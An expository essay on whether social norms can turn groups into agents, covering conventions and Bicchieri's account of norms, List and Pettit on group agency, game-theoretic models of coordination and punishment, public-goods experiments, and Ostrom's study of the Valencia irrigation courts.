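# How shared norms let groups act as agents

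## Norms, agents and groups

Group agency is the capacity of an organised group, such as a firm, a court or a state, to pursue goals as an agent distinct from its members. People take it for granted when they say that a company wants to expand or that a government has changed its mind. Social norms are, roughly, the unwritten rules that people keep because others keep them and expect the same in return. They help explain how many separate people come to behave with enough order for such talk to seem natural. Whether norms can also help turn a crowd into something with aims of its own depends a good deal on how "norm", "agent" and "group" are defined, and people use all three words loosely.

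### Conventions, social norms and shared values

The philosopher David Lewis shaped the modern study of convention with a 1969 book that restated an idea of David Hume's in game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. His account is still arguably the received view in philosophy, according to *Convention for One Thought* (2026). It starts from coordination problems, in which several people want their actions to fit together and can do so in more than one way. Greetings are the standard example. Some groups shake hands, others bow or kiss on the cheek, and any of these works so long as the group settles on one. In a smaller example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007), two people want to have dinner together at either Luigi's or Fabio's. Each gets a payoff of 1 if they turn up at the same restaurant, whichever it is, and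 0 if they do not.

If the pair dine together every Thursday and always go to Luigi's, they may have a convention. Lewis's definition concerns a regularity R in what the members of a population do in a recurring situation. R is a convention if the following five things are true and are also common knowledge, which means that everyone knows them, everyone knows that everyone knows them, and so on:

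1. All the members conform to R.
2. Each of them expects the others to do so.
3. Their preferences about the possible combinations of actions are roughly alike.
4. Everyone prefers that everyone conform to R, provided that at least all but one do.
5. There is a rival regularity, incompatible with R, and everyone would prefer general conformity to the rival if at least all but one conformed to that instead.

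The last clause makes conventions arbitrary: they could have been otherwise. They also sustain themselves, because nobody gains by departing from R alone. A driver in a country where everyone else keeps to the right has an excellent reason to keep to the right. (Lewis later relaxed the definition to allow for occasional exceptions.)

Keeping a convention costs people little, since each mostly wants to do what the rest do. Keeping a social norm often does cost something. Someone who cuts a cake into equal parts gives up the chance of a larger slice. The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri, in *The Grammar of Society* (2006), therefore places social norms in what game theorists call mixed-motive situations, where people's interests conflict but all of them could gain by cooperating. Her full definition stands in the book's opening chapter, *The Rules We Live By*. A rule is a social norm in a population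 if enough of its members know that the rule exists and which situations it covers, and prefer to follow it on condition that they hold two beliefs:

- an **empirical expectation**, the belief that enough other people follow the rule in such situations;
- a **normative expectation**, the belief that enough other people think one ought to follow it.

These two beliefs are enough for some people. Others conform only if they also believe that people around them might apply sanctions, meaning acts of approval or disapproval, from a frown to a fine. The sanctions for social norms are informal, and Bicchieri mentions gossip, open censure and ostracism.

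The conditional preference in this definition separates social norms from behaviour that people would choose regardless of what they expect of others. Bicchieri brushes her teeth whether or not she expects anyone else to, so toothbrushing is not a social norm, even though millions of people do it every morning. But she would not ask for a salary in proportion to her education if she expected her co-workers to go by seniority. She also distinguishes between a norm that exists and a norm that people follow. A norm exists if enough people would conform given the right expectations, even when those expectations have collapsed and hardly anyone conforms. Bicchieri thinks that people mostly follow norms without reasoning through these conditions, and notice the underlying beliefs only when something upsets those beliefs.

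A shared value is something that most members of a group consider good, whether or not any rule of conduct follows from it. Conventions, norms and values often occur together, but each can occur alone. The two diners have a convention of eating at Luigi's. They have no norm as long as neither thinks the other has a duty to eat there, and no shared value favours Luigi's over Fabio's.

A norm can persist even if most people don't hold the value behind it. Bicchieri describes a community of women who all wear a veil, although most of them may dislike it and may not believe that anyone ought to wear it. They keep wearing it because each believes that enough others think she ought to. Since nobody admits her dislike, each woman may even take the others' veils as evidence that they believe in wearing them. This norm is not a convention in Lewis's sense either, because a woman who dislikes the veil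 need not prefer that the others keep wearing it.

People can share a value without having a working norm that supports it. Bicchieri imagines a culture in which many people condemn corruption and the law forbids paying off officials, yet bribery is widespread and tolerated. An observer who knew that someone there condemned corruption still could not tell whether that person would pay a bribe. On Bicchieri's definition, a norm against bribery might still exist in this culture, even though few people follow it, if enough people would stop paying once they expected others to stop and to disapprove of anyone who kept paying.

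The case of the diners is less secure than it looks, because Lewis argued that conventions tend to become norms. After a year of Thursdays, a diner left alone at Luigi's would probably reproach the one who stayed away, and with some reason, since the absentee acted against both their preferences. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts, the philosopher Margaret Gilbert replied that a tendency is not enough, because people could in principle keep a Lewisian convention without regarding it as a norm or punishing anyone who broke it. She concluded that Lewis had missed something essential to conventions. She also thought his demand for near-universal conformity too strict, since a social circle might have a convention of sending thank-you notes after dinner parties even if few of its members still send them. Lewis's narrower notion is more useful here because it separates the fact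 that people coordinate from their belief that they ought to, while Gilbert's would combine the two.

### What makes something an agent

Something can be an agent without being a person or even alive. In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, which builds on a book he wrote with the philosopher Philip Pettit, List (2021) gives three conditions that any agent must meet. It must have representational states, which encode how things are, and motivational states, which encode how it would like things to be, and it must be able to act on its surroundings on the basis of both. With some caution, one can call these states beliefs and desires. List gives the example of going to the kitchen because he wants tea and believes that there is some.

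List and Pettit's best-known example is a simple robot, which *Five elements of group agency* (Pettit 2023) describes again. The robot's one goal is to keep the objects on a table top upright. It represents those objects through receptors that scan the glasses, cups and bottles and register which are lying on their sides. When a bottle falls over, the robot rolls up to it, grasps it and lifts it, adjusting its movements to the bottle's size, shape, distance and direction. It may misjudge where an object is in odd lighting, or knock a glass near the edge onto the floor. It is still an agent, because under normal conditions it forms accurate representations and acts on them in ways that serve its goal.

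Pettit contrasts the robot with a sunflower, which reliably turns to face the sun but adjusts only to the angle of the light. He says the sunflower lacks purposive flexibility, the capacity to pursue a goal across significantly different circumstances by adjusting what one does. This standard is low, since it does not require consciousness, feeling or any grasp of right and wrong. List treats moral agency as a further and more demanding matter.

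### Collections, joint action and group agents

Many groups fall far short of even this standard. People born in the 1990s, for example, belong to the same generation, but a generation has no way to form or revise a plan. It is a mere collection, like List's example of the pedestrians who happen to be on a street at a given moment. Treating those pedestrians as a single agent does not help explain what they do.

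People who act together are a harder case. Pettit describes strangers on a beach who see a child in danger in the water. Each wants to save the child, none can or will do it alone, and all can see that the obvious plan is to form a human chain. They form it and bring the child in. This is joint action, in which several agents do something together on purpose. Few would deny that the rescuers acted together, but accounts differ on what exactly makes an action joint. In Gilbert's account, for instance, it rests on a joint commitment, which the people involved make together and none can cancel alone.

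In Pettit's view, people at a beach who cooperate to save a child in the water do not thereby form a further agent. Nothing about the group settles what it would have done if a life raft had been lying on the sand, or if the same people had been out hiking and had seen the child in trouble on a crumbling cliff. One could only guess what plan such helpful individuals would come up with. List similarly holds that when workers strike or villagers cooperate to provide a public good, agency remains with the individuals, even where they share intentions and all gain from cooperating.

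A company, a church or a club has what Pettit calls "a plan, as it were, for making plans". Its procedures determine how it will pursue its purposes when circumstances change, and they keep working when members are replaced. A group agent is an organised group that itself meets the conditions for being an agent. Pettit adds that human members must go along with the arrangement knowingly, each playing a part and accepting that the others play theirs, but they need not do so freely. Workers who sign up because the alternative is starvation still help make up the firm.

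Imagine an association of forty farmers who share one irrigation canal. Each farmer opens the gate to their field only on their allotted day, and neighbours scold anyone who takes water out of turn. Every spring the farmers elect a committee of five, which keeps the common fund, decides on repairs and signs contracts in the association's name.

### Groups and their members

Many people would take a statement about what the association wants as shorthand for what its members want. Similarly, List notes that saying Microsoft intends to increase its profits might just mean that its managers, board members or shareholders intend this. The summative view is the general rule that a group has an attitude or trait only if most of its members have it. This rule seems right for generations and pedestrians. Saying that the people on the street are worried about rain seems to mean only that most of them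 are.

The shorthand reading fits the association less well. Suppose the committee votes to replace the main sluice gate and hires a builder. Most of the forty farmers have not heard of the plan, and several would rather have patched the old gate. By any ordinary standard, the association has decided to replace the gate, even though most of its members have decided nothing. A defender of the shorthand reading can claim that "the association" meant the five committee members all along. But that defender has already given up counting all the members, and the claim becomes harder to defend if the committee ever has to adopt a conclusion that most of the five reject. This could happen through the discursive dilemma, in which majority votes on connected questions turn out inconsistent although every voter is consistent.

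List has a broader reason for rejecting the shorthand reading. Economists use the same concepts of belief and goal to model firms as they do to model individuals, and some scholars of international relations model states this way too. List argues that if economists cannot explain a firm's behavior without these concepts, that is a provisional reason to think the firm really has goals. This holds even when people inside the firm disagree, as long as explaining its behavior still requires those concepts.

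A group can be an agent without having a spirit that exists apart from its members and controls them, because facts about the group can supervene on facts about the members. This means that the facts about the group cannot differ unless some facts about the members differ. A picture on a screen supervenes on the pixels in the same way. It may show a face although no single pixel does, but nobody could alter the face without altering some pixels. Similarly, the association could not have decided to keep its old gate unless somebody on the committee had voted differently or the farmers had given the committee different powers. The association's decision can depend on its members in this way even if most farmers did not want a new gate.

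So the summative view and belief in a collective spirit are not the only options. In *Group agency and social ontology*, List says that, on his and Pettit's view, social scientists often have to ascribe intentional states to groups, but group agency still has "individualistic" foundations. *Groups with Minds of Their Own* (Pettit 2003) discusses institutional persons and the natural persons who sustain them. Supervenience does not establish that any group is an agent, since a traffic jam supervenes on what drivers do, but nobody attributes goals to it.

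### From norms to group agents

These notions suggest a path from individual conduct to group agency, though each step could fail. Norms produce coordinated conduct, which may become joint action, which may in turn become the action of a group agent. On the canal, the rule about turns keeps forty gates from opening on the same morning. The farmers may also clear the silt together before the season starts. If the committee can respond to a drought or a broken bank on everyone's behalf, the association itself may be acting.

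People can know a norm well and still not do what it prescribes. Bicchieri cites the anthropologist Colin Turnbull's 1972 study of the Ik, starving hunter-gatherers who had norms of sharing and returning favours. They mended leaking roofs at night so that no neighbour could offer help they would later have to repay, and they hunted alone and in secret to avoid sharing the catch. The norms influenced their behaviour, but led to avoidance instead of cooperation.

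People can coordinate their conduct without sharing a purpose. Drivers who all keep to the right avoid one another, though each is on a separate errand. The farmers might likewise keep to their days only to escape a scolding, without intending to run the canal together.

Joint action may also go no further than the beach rescuers' did. Farmers who clear the silt one weekend and then go home have no settled way of dealing with the next problem. Pettit holds that individuals get past this point and become a group agent when they undertake to reason at the collective level. Townsend (2013), in *Being and Becoming in the Theory of Group Agency*, objects that it is hard to see how a collection of people could take that step unless it were already an agent.

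A group might also become an agent in some other way. Pettit counts ant colonies and beehives as agents made up of smaller agents, though their members behave more or less mechanically and have nothing like normative expectations. He doubts that people could form a group agent this way, since they regard what they do for a group as their own action, for which others may hold them responsible. But even among people, a joint intention may not be necessary. Most scholars think that a group agent requires a group intention, according to *Group Agency*, an overview that shares its title with List and Pettit's book, but List and Pettit allow that one can form without any joint intention in certain circumstances.

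## What game theory says norms can do

Game theorists assume separate people, each with their own preferences and expectations, and ask when it makes sense for each of them to follow a rule. Most of their models involve no joint intention or loyalty to a group. These models are a useful check on claims about group agency, because any order that appears in them could also appear in a group that isn't an agent.

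### Picking one arrangement out of several

Two farmers on the canal have gates that draw on the same stretch of water. Each can open their gate on Monday or Tuesday. If they choose different days, both fields get a good soaking, worth 1 to each farmer. If they choose the same day, the flow is too weak for either field and both farmers get 0. A farmer who expects her neighbour to open on Monday does best to open on Tuesday, and if he expects her to do that, he does best to open on Monday. Game theorists call such a combination of choices a Nash equilibrium, because nobody could do better by changing only their own choice. The farmers would also be in equilibrium if they swapped days, and the payoffs don't favour either arrangement.

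A convention settles the matter by changing what the farmers expect, without changing the payoffs. If she has had Tuesdays for years, both expect her to have Tuesday next week, and acting on that expectation makes it come true. Lewis used precedent to explain how people settle on one equilibrium, and the economist Thomas Schelling used focal points, which are solutions that stand out from the rest. Bicchieri considers both explanations incomplete. A solution can stand out to everyone only if they all describe the situation the same way, and the theorist has to assume that they do.

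Some rules do more than select among existing equilibria. *A Unified Social Ontology* (Guala and Hindriks 2014) describes two herding peoples, which it calls the Nuer and the Dinka, who graze opposite banks of a river until it dries up, leaving all the land open to both. If both sides try to graze the same patch, they fight and get 0 each. If both stay away, they get 1 each. If only one side grazes, it gets 2 and the other gets 1. In each of the two obvious equilibria, the same side always gives way, but the payoffs don't determine which side that should be. If each side tossed its own coin to decide whether to graze, each would average 1, which is no better than never using the land.

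Suppose someone tosses a coin in public and announces who may graze. Each side averages 1.5, and neither gains by ignoring the announcement, because the winners would give up good grazing and the losers would start a fight. This is a correlated equilibrium, which Robert Aumann first studied in the 1970s. People base their choices on an outside event, and nobody gains by being the only one to ignore it. In the story, the dry riverbed serves the same purpose as the coin, with the Nuer grazing north of it and the Dinka south.

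Gintis (2010), in *Social norms as choreography*, argues that most social norms work this way, and likens a norm to a choreographer. In one of his examples, cars in a town keep meeting at crossings. Without signals, both cars stop, and for a wide range of payoffs that is the only equilibrium. The town then puts up lights that show Go in one direction and Stop in the other. It switches them often enough, and watches drivers closely enough, that nobody gains by running them. Obeying the lights is now an equilibrium, although it was not an option in the original game.

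The gains from a shared norm can be large. Gintis also considers rivals who contest a territory. Suppose the territory is worth 10 points and an injury takes away 12. If the rivals can't tell their positions apart, then in the only equilibrium where both use the same strategy, they fight so often that each averages less than 1 point. If both accept that whoever arrived first may keep the territory, the average rises to 5.

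Gintis attaches two conditions to this. First, people must have common priors, which roughly means they start with the same beliefs about how likely different states of their world are. He thinks a common culture supplies these, and that people who disagree fundamentally about the structure of their social life will not follow the same choreography. Second, the signals must reflect at least as much information as the people acting on them have. Where they do not, a norm survives only if people will follow it even when they would gain by breaking it. For example, if a town pays its police the equivalent of 10 for each accurate crime report, and a suspect secretly offers an officer 15 to forget what he saw, the officer will file the report only if honesty is worth more than 5 to him. In Gintis's account, that depends on how strong a culture of honesty the officer has absorbed from the force.

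Guala and Hindriks use correlated equilibria to settle an old dispute about whether institutions are rules or equilibria. A Nuer herder sees a rule to graze land north of the old river and keep off the rest, while an outside observer sees a regularity that nobody has reason to break. Hindriks and Guala (2015), in *Institutions, rules, and equilibria*, call the combination "rules-in-equilibrium". On their view, a word like "property" is shorthand for a bundle of such rules. If the herders called the northern land Nuer property, which only the Nuer may graze, they would still be following the same rule. The word becomes useful when the rules also cover ploughing, renting and selling.

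None of this explains why the herders look to the riverbed rather than, say, the weather. Guala and Hindriks leave that question to history, psychology and biology. In *Evolution of social norms and correlated equilibria*, Morsky and Akçay model one way such a norm could arise. People in the model hold competing "superstitions" about what they should do in response to natural events. Evolutionary competition among these beliefs can leave the whole population with a self-enforcing norm, even though the events have no inherent meaning.

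### When breaking the rule pays

No signal helps if each person is better off breaking the rule, whatever the others do. Suppose four of the farmers each have 20 units of money or labour that they can put into repairing the canal. Every unit given returns 0.4 units to each of the four, including the giver. The group gets back 1.6 units for each one given, so the repairs are well worth doing, but the giver ends up 0.6 units worse off.

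| What the farmers do | One farmer's payoff | Payoff to each of the other three |
|---|---|---|
| All four give everything | 32 | 32 |
| He keeps his 20, the others give | 44 | 24 |
| He gives, the others keep theirs | 8 | 28 |
| Nobody gives | 20 | 20 |

Economists call this a public goods game. The farmer gains 12 units by keeping his 20, whatever the others do. He gets 44 instead of 32 if they all give, and 20 instead of 8 if none of them do. The same is true for each of his neighbours, so the only equilibrium is for nobody to give, even though all four would prefer the 32 units each would get if everyone gave.

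A norm can change this if breaking it carries a penalty. Following earlier work by Sue Crawford and Elinor Ostrom, Guala and Hindriks subtract an amount, delta (δ), from the payoff of anyone who breaks the norm. The penalty might be a fine, the neighbours' resentment or the farmer's own guilt. If δ is more than 12, a farmer who expects the other three to give does better by giving too. With δ at 15, for example, free riding yields 29 and giving yields 32.

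In their version, the norm requires people to cooperate only with those who cooperate. If nobody expects others to give, keeping everything is still an equilibrium. So the norm turns the farmers' dilemma into a coordination problem with one good solution and one bad one. Bicchieri thinks social norms in general transform mixed-motive games in this way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) explains that, in her view, someone who knows of a cooperative norm and has the right expectations about other people no longer prefers to cheat when others cooperate.

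A small calculation shows how much the expectations matter. Suppose a farmer thinks there is a probability p that the other three will all give, and that otherwise none of them will. Giving costs him 12 units in either case, but he incurs δ only if he keeps his units when they give. He therefore does better by giving if

pδ > 12.

When δ is 15, he has to be more than 80 per cent sure that his neighbours will give, but when δ is 24, he only has to think it more likely than not. So even when everyone cares about a norm, it can fail just because each person doubts that the others will follow it.

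The δ term in the payoffs represents how strong a norm is, but it doesn't explain why anyone feels bound by the norm. Guala and Hindriks accept this because they suspect that the authority of norms has several sources. Lahno (2016), however, surveys the accounts of Gintis and Bicchieri in *Norms as Equilibria* and concludes that traditional rational choice theory probably cannot, even in principle, fully explain what makes norms binding or how they motivate people.

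### Who pays for the punishing

If the free rider feels no guilt, somebody else has to punish him. Suppose that each unit a farmer spends on punishment takes three units from him. The others must then spend more than 4 units in total to turn his gain of 12 into a loss. A farmer who did this alone would go from the 24 she earned as a contributor to less than 20, which is worse than if nobody had repaired the canal. If they play only once, she gets nothing in return, and a free rider who knows that she cares only about her own payoff has no reason to fear her.

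Repetition helps somewhat. If the punishment made him contribute again next season, each contributor would earn 32 instead of 24, and a lone punisher might well recover what she had spent. But the other two would gain the same 8 units without spending anything, so each of the three would rather that one of the others did the punishing. This is the second-order free-rider problem, a problem about enforcing norms that has the same structure as the one the norm was there to solve.

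Large groups, such as the irrigation association with its forty members, cannot easily rely on simple reciprocity either. Henrich and Boyd (2001) report that in evolutionary models of a repeated prisoner's dilemma with many players, natural selection is unlikely to favour cooperation in groups of more than about ten unless the members are very closely related.

*The evolution of altruistic punishment* (Boyd, Gintis and colleagues, 2003) cites laboratory and field data suggesting that people punish those who do not cooperate even in one-off encounters. This makes the farmers' threat more believable, but it doesn't explain how such a disposition could have evolved when people without it avoid the burden of punishing. *The evolution of cooperation in heterogeneous populations* (Bowles and Gintis, 2003) mentions the possibility that, if groups die out often enough, punishers spread because their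 groups keep useful norms and survive.

In *An Evolutionary Approach to Norms* (1986), Axelrod suggested that groups might have metanorms, under which people also punish anyone who fails to punish. He explored the idea by simulating an evolving population, which *Axelrod's metanorms models* describes as 20 players, each with a level of boldness and a level of vengefulness from 0 to 7, making 64 possible strategies. More successful players had more offspring on average. One later attempt to rebuild the simulation gave conditional support to his conclusion that two tiers of punishment can establish a norm, but other researchers got the opposite results by running the model for longer or slightly changing its parameters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also points out a logical problem: whoever enforces the metanorm faces the original temptation one level up.

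Reputation is more promising because it allows some punishments that take little from the punisher. In another of Gintis's models, one person in each period can help another. The helper gives up c, and the person in need gains a larger benefit, b. Everyone begins in good standing. The rule is to help if, and only if, the other person is in good standing, and anyone who breaks it permanently loses good standing. Refusing to help a cheat punishes them and lets the punisher keep c.

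The rule is an equilibrium if people care enough about the future. Let d be the weight they give to next period's payoffs relative to this period's, and q the chance of being the next person who needs help. Then helping pays if

d > c / (c + q(b − c)).

If help costs 4 and is worth 12, the discount factor d must exceed two-thirds when the chance of needing help is one in four, and about 0.95 when it is one in forty. A farmer in a large association may therefore have to be very patient for a good reputation to justify helping others.

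People also have to know one another's standing. If they know only whether a person helped last time, they cannot tell whether a refusal was selfish or the proper response to a cheat. Gintis shows that there is then no equilibrium in which people help according to a definite rule, even if they can see any fixed number of past actions. There is an equilibrium in which they sometimes help at random, but nobody has a positive reason to keep to it without at least a slight commitment to the norm itself.

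A group that relies on reputation therefore needs a way to agree on who has done wrong. Hadfield and Weingast (2012), in *What is Law?*, build a model of legal order around this need. The model has no police or central enforcer, so people deter wrongdoing entirely by collective punishment, which can be as simple as many individuals refusing to deal with an offender. Hadfield and Weingast see examples of such order in medieval Iceland, Gold Rush California and the merchant guilds of medieval Europe.

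Suppose a farmer opens her gate a day early because her seedlings are dying. Half the association thinks this is theft and the other half thinks it is an emergency. If a boycott hurts her only when most of her neighbours join, even someone who is sure of her guilt has little reason to go first. According to the economics website Econlib's summary of Hadfield and Weingast's account, such a community needs a single classification of conduct as acceptable or unacceptable, known to everyone and maintained by an institution. If the farmers elect a water judge and he publicly rules that it was theft, each of them can expect the others to act on the ruling. This coordinates punishment as the public coin toss coordinated grazing. It greatly reduces the risk of punishing alone, though each farmer must still prefer joining the boycott to sitting it out.

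### Rules that help nobody

The same reasoning applies to rules that do no good. Suppose that custom obliges each farmer to burn 20 units of grain at midsummer. A farmer will burn his grain if he would lose more than 20 units' worth when his neighbours punished him for refusing. If they would also punish anyone who didn't help punish him, each has a reason to enforce the custom. As long as everyone complies, nobody has to punish anybody, so maintaining the custom takes little effort. It could continue even after every farmer had stopped believing in it.

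*Punishment allows the evolution of cooperation (or anything else) in sizable groups* (Boyd and Richerson 1992) states its general result in its title. Theorists have tried to explain duels and honour killings on similar lines, and in some experiments punishment by peers kept inefficient norms in place (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy).

So the fact that a group keeps a norm does not show that the norm is useful to the group, or was ever meant to be. Krasnow, Delton and colleagues (2015), in *Group Cooperation without Group Selection*, describe two rival explanations for why so many groups have norms that favour cooperation. One is that people learn whatever norms their group has, and groups with cooperative norms tend to win out over the others. The other is that people everywhere share an evolved psychology specialised for cooperating in groups. Even if the first explanation is right,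 competition among groups could spread a norm without any group pursuing it as a goal.

### Asking what we should do

So far each farmer has asked what to do, given what the others are likely to do. Sometimes that question has no good answer even when the right course seems plain. Suppose two farmers can each work on the upper or the lower stretch of the canal, and cannot talk first. If both go to the upper stretch, each gains 2. If both go to the lower stretch, each gains 1. If they split up, they gain nothing. They should obviously both go to the upper stretch. Yet as the philosopher Gold explains, standard game theory cannot recommend this, because both choosing the lower stretch is an equilibrium too. Each farmer should go where he or she expects the other to go, and the other's choice depends on the same kind of expectation.

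Kindness does not solve their problem. If each cared only about their combined gains, the upper stretch would be worth 4 to each of them and the lower stretch 2, so they would face the same problem with larger payoffs.

Michael Bacharach and Robert Sugden separately proposed that people in such situations sometimes ask "what should we do?" instead. By Bacharach's definition, quoted in *What Is Team Reasoning?*, a person who team reasons considers everything that she and her teammates could do between them, identifies the combination that would be best, and carries out her own share of it. For the two farmers, the best combination is for both to go to the upper stretch, so each goes there. In the public goods game, it is for everyone to give, which earns the four farmers 128 units in total, compared with 116 if there is one free rider and 80 if nobody gives. A team reasoner would therefore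 give without the threat of a sanction.

She would also be taking a risk, because she ends up with 8 if the other three are still asking what each should do for himself. Team reasoners need to know who else is on the team, and a norm may help. A settled custom about who clears the silt in spring makes it fairly clear who belongs and what each person's part is.

Sugden defines people as a team to the extent that they see themselves as belonging to one, so teams are easy to form, and the strangers on the beach could have been one for ten minutes. He also allows that a team may act on an objective that none of its members privately shares. A group of friends might follow a ranking that puts pubs above wine bars, even though each of them prefers wine bars. This is the closest these theories come to a collective goal. Even so, the goal affects what the team does through each member's own reasoning,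 and a team can meet Sugden's definition without having a way to revise that goal or to make plans when circumstances change, as Pettit expects of a group agent.

### Stable patterns and collective goals

People in an equilibrium, like the drivers who all keep to the right, need not share a purpose, and they may not even want the result. Gintis thinks the rule that the first arrival keeps the territory applies to territorial animals as well as to people, and two animals that avoid a fight this way are still rivals. The farmers who burn their grain are a harder case for inferring a group's goals from its stable behavior, because burning grain would then count as a goal of the village even if every villager hated doing it.

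Guala and Hindriks note that most equilibrium theorists assume no attitudes beyond individual preferences and expectations. According to *Understanding Institutions*, a review of Guala's later book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, his own account of institutions will make theories based on joint intentions superfluous if it succeeds. Game theorists can treat a firm or a state as a single player, but they then assume from the start that it is an agent.

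Bicchieri calls equilibrium accounts of norms "inescapably static", since they describe an arrangement people have already reached without explaining how they reached it. A group agent would have to respond when the arrangement stopped serving the group's purposes. In a drought, forty farmers might keep opening their irrigation gates on the old days while half the crop died, because none of them could do better by changing days alone.

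## What experiments and field studies with people show

Many people will pay to punish a free rider they don't expect to meet again, which people who cared only about their own earnings would never do. Researchers have investigated for decades when people do this and what it achieves. They have also watched conventions form among strangers, studied farming communities that have shared water for centuries, and asked whether groups have traits that their members lack. Most of these studies measure how well people coordinate or cooperate, and very few address whether the group itself is an agent.

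### Paying to punish

Fehr and Gächter (1999), in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, had 112 students play the four farmers' canal game in groups of four. The payoffs were the same, and each player received 20 new tokens every round. The students played ten rounds of this basic public goods game and another ten in which they could also punish one another after seeing what each had given. A player could assign up to ten points to another player, and each point cut the target's earnings for that round by a tenth. The punisher paid 1 token to assign one point and 30 tokens to assign ten.

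Fehr and Gächter tried to remove every selfish reason for punishing. The players were anonymous, and their screens listed the others' contributions in random order, so nobody could acquire a reputation. In three of the five sessions, the players moved into new, randomly chosen groups after every round. In the other two, the same four people stayed together, but even they had nothing to gain from punishing in the tenth round. Selfish players who reasoned backwards from that round would not have punished in the earlier ones either.

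The average contributions, out of 20 tokens, were very different from what selfish players would have given:

| | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| New groups, all ten rounds | 3.7 | 11.5 |
| New groups, last round | 1.9 | 12.3 |
| Same group, all ten rounds | 7.5 | 17.0 |
| Same group, last round | 3.2 | 18.2 |

Some sessions began with the punishment rounds and others ended with them. In both, contributions jumped or fell as soon as the rules changed, so the players were evidently responding to the threat of punishment and not just learning the game. Players did punish low contributors. In the groups that stayed together, someone who gave at least 14 tokens less than the others' average received 6.8 punishment points on average, which would take away about two-thirds of their earnings for the round. Free riding also provoked strong negative emotions in those who had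 cooperated, and Fehr and Gächter think these emotions make the threat believable.

In Fehr and Gächter's experiment, players who could punish one another converged on a common contribution only when their groups stayed together. In those groups, 82.5 per cent of players gave all 20 tokens in the final round. In the last round without punishment, 53 per cent of the same people gave nothing. When the groups changed every round, final contributions with punishment were scattered over the whole range, and the most popular choice, 15 tokens, was made by only 14 per cent of players. Fehr and Gächter had expected that a shared history would help people form accurate beliefs about one another and settle on a norm. Because they varied the opportunity to punish, their results are strong evidence that sanctions raise contributions in small groups, but weaker evidence about how far the players felt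 bound by a rule.

### Punishing people who give

An unpleasant laboratory result parallels Boyd and Richerson's argument that punishment can stabilise almost any behaviour. In *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008) ran nearly the same game with 1,120 undergraduates in 16 cities. Groups of four stayed together for ten rounds with punishment and ten without, and each token spent on punishment took three from its target. Students everywhere punished people who gave less than they did. In some cities they were just as hard on people who gave as much as they did or more.

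Herrmann and his co-authors call this antisocial punishment. It was rarest in Boston and most severe in Muscat, with Athens close behind. The cities with more of it had lower contributions, and the relation was very close, with a rank correlation of −0.90. These are the average contributions in seven of the cities, again out of 20:

| City | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Boston | 9.3 | 18.0 |
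| Copenhagen | 11.5 | 17.7 |
| Melbourne | 4.9 | 14.1 |
| Seoul | 7.9 | 14.7 |
| Istanbul | 5.4 | 7.1 |
| Muscat | 10.0 | 9.9 |
| Athens | 6.4 | 5.7 |

Of students in the 16 cities, those in Melbourne contributed the least when nobody could punish, but more than twice as much as those in Athens once punishment was possible. In five of the cities, the opportunity to punish made no significant difference to contributions. Earlier experiments in the United States and Western Europe had always found an increase, so researchers who worked only there could easily have mistaken a local result for a general one.

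Revenge probably explains a good deal of this. The players never learned who had punished them, but a free rider could guess that it was one of the people who had given more. Across the whole sample, people who had received more punishment in one round did more antisocial punishing in the next. Herrmann and colleagues suggest that some players may also have wanted to come out ahead of everyone else, or resented people whose generosity made them look bad. Others may have punished anyone who gave unusually much or unusually little.

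Herrmann and his co-authors also compared punishment with attitudes in each country, using the World Values Survey, which asks how far people think tax evasion, benefit fraud and fare dodging can be justified. Where people condemned these acts more strongly, students punished free riders harder and contributors less. This antisocial punishment of contributors was also more severe where the rule of law was weak. They conclude that the power to punish benefits a group only if strong norms of cooperation accompany it. However, the 16 cities lie in only 15 countries, and countries with strong civic norms differ from the rest in many other ways. The experiment establishes that comparable students behaved very differently in identical games, but the evidence that norms explain the difference is correlational.

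Even where punishment raises contributions, it may not leave people better off, because both the punisher and the punished lose money. In *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games*, Alsobay, Rand and colleagues (2025) tried to find out when punishment does leave people better off. They varied 14 features of the game at once, while most experimenters change only one or two at a time. These features included group size (2 to 20), the number of rounds (1 to 30), the cost of punishing and whether the players could chat. The team recruited 7,100 people online and ran 360 versions of the game, in pairs that differed only in whether punishment was allowed.

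In the first wave of games, which covered 320 of the 360 versions, punishment raised average contributions from 73 to 80 per cent of what players had. But it lowered efficiency from 0.71 to 0.63, on a scale where 0 is what a group earns if nobody gives and 1 is what it earns if everyone gives everything. A second wave of new games, with the analysis fixed in advance, showed the same rise in contributions and a smaller fall in efficiency, from 0.72 to 0.68. That smaller fall was just within the range that chance could explain.

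The effect of punishment varied widely around these averages. In one version of the game from the second wave, punishment cut efficiency from 0.72 to 0.40, and in another it raised efficiency from 0.63 to 0.81. The best single predictor was whether the players could communicate. Most of the features also interacted. For instance, the benefit of a longer game depended on whether people could talk. Communication may matter so much because people who can talk can agree on what everyone ought to give before anyone pays to enforce it, although Alsobay and colleagues measured earnings, not agreement. Their result makes it hard to defend any general claim that punishment works or that it doesn't.

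### Who watches the water

Elinor Ostrom studied people who had written their own rules, unlike laboratory groups, which last an hour or two and follow rules that somebody else wrote. Her 1990 book *Governing the Commons* compares communities that had managed a shared pasture, forest, fishery or water supply for generations with others that had failed. One of the successful cases is the *huerta* of Valencia in Spain, an irrigated plain whose farmers face much the same problems as the forty farmers on their canal. Eighty-four irrigators from two of Valencia's canals met at a monastery in 1435 to approve written regulations, and the farmers there had probably been making rules together for centuries before that.

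The farmers on a canal take water in a fixed order. On his turn, a farmer may take as much as he needs without wasting it, but if he isn't ready to open his gate when the water arrives, he must wait for the next round. Much of the monitoring takes no extra effort, because the next farmer is already waiting for the water and will notice if his neighbour takes too long. The farmers also employ guards to patrol the canals and elect an official called a syndic to run each canal. On Thursday mornings the syndics sit as a water court outside the cathedral, where they hear complaints in public, without lawyers, and fine offenders.

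This arrangement helps solve the second-order free-rider problem, since farmers who all contribute to the guards' wages don't have to wait for a volunteer to punish offenders. The court also serves as Hadfield and Weingast's public classifier, because everyone can learn from it what counts as an offence. Ostrom was struck by how low the first fines were in her successful cases, though penalties rose for people who kept offending or did serious harm. A small fine can remind someone that others are watching, without driving away a farmer who took water once in a desperate week.

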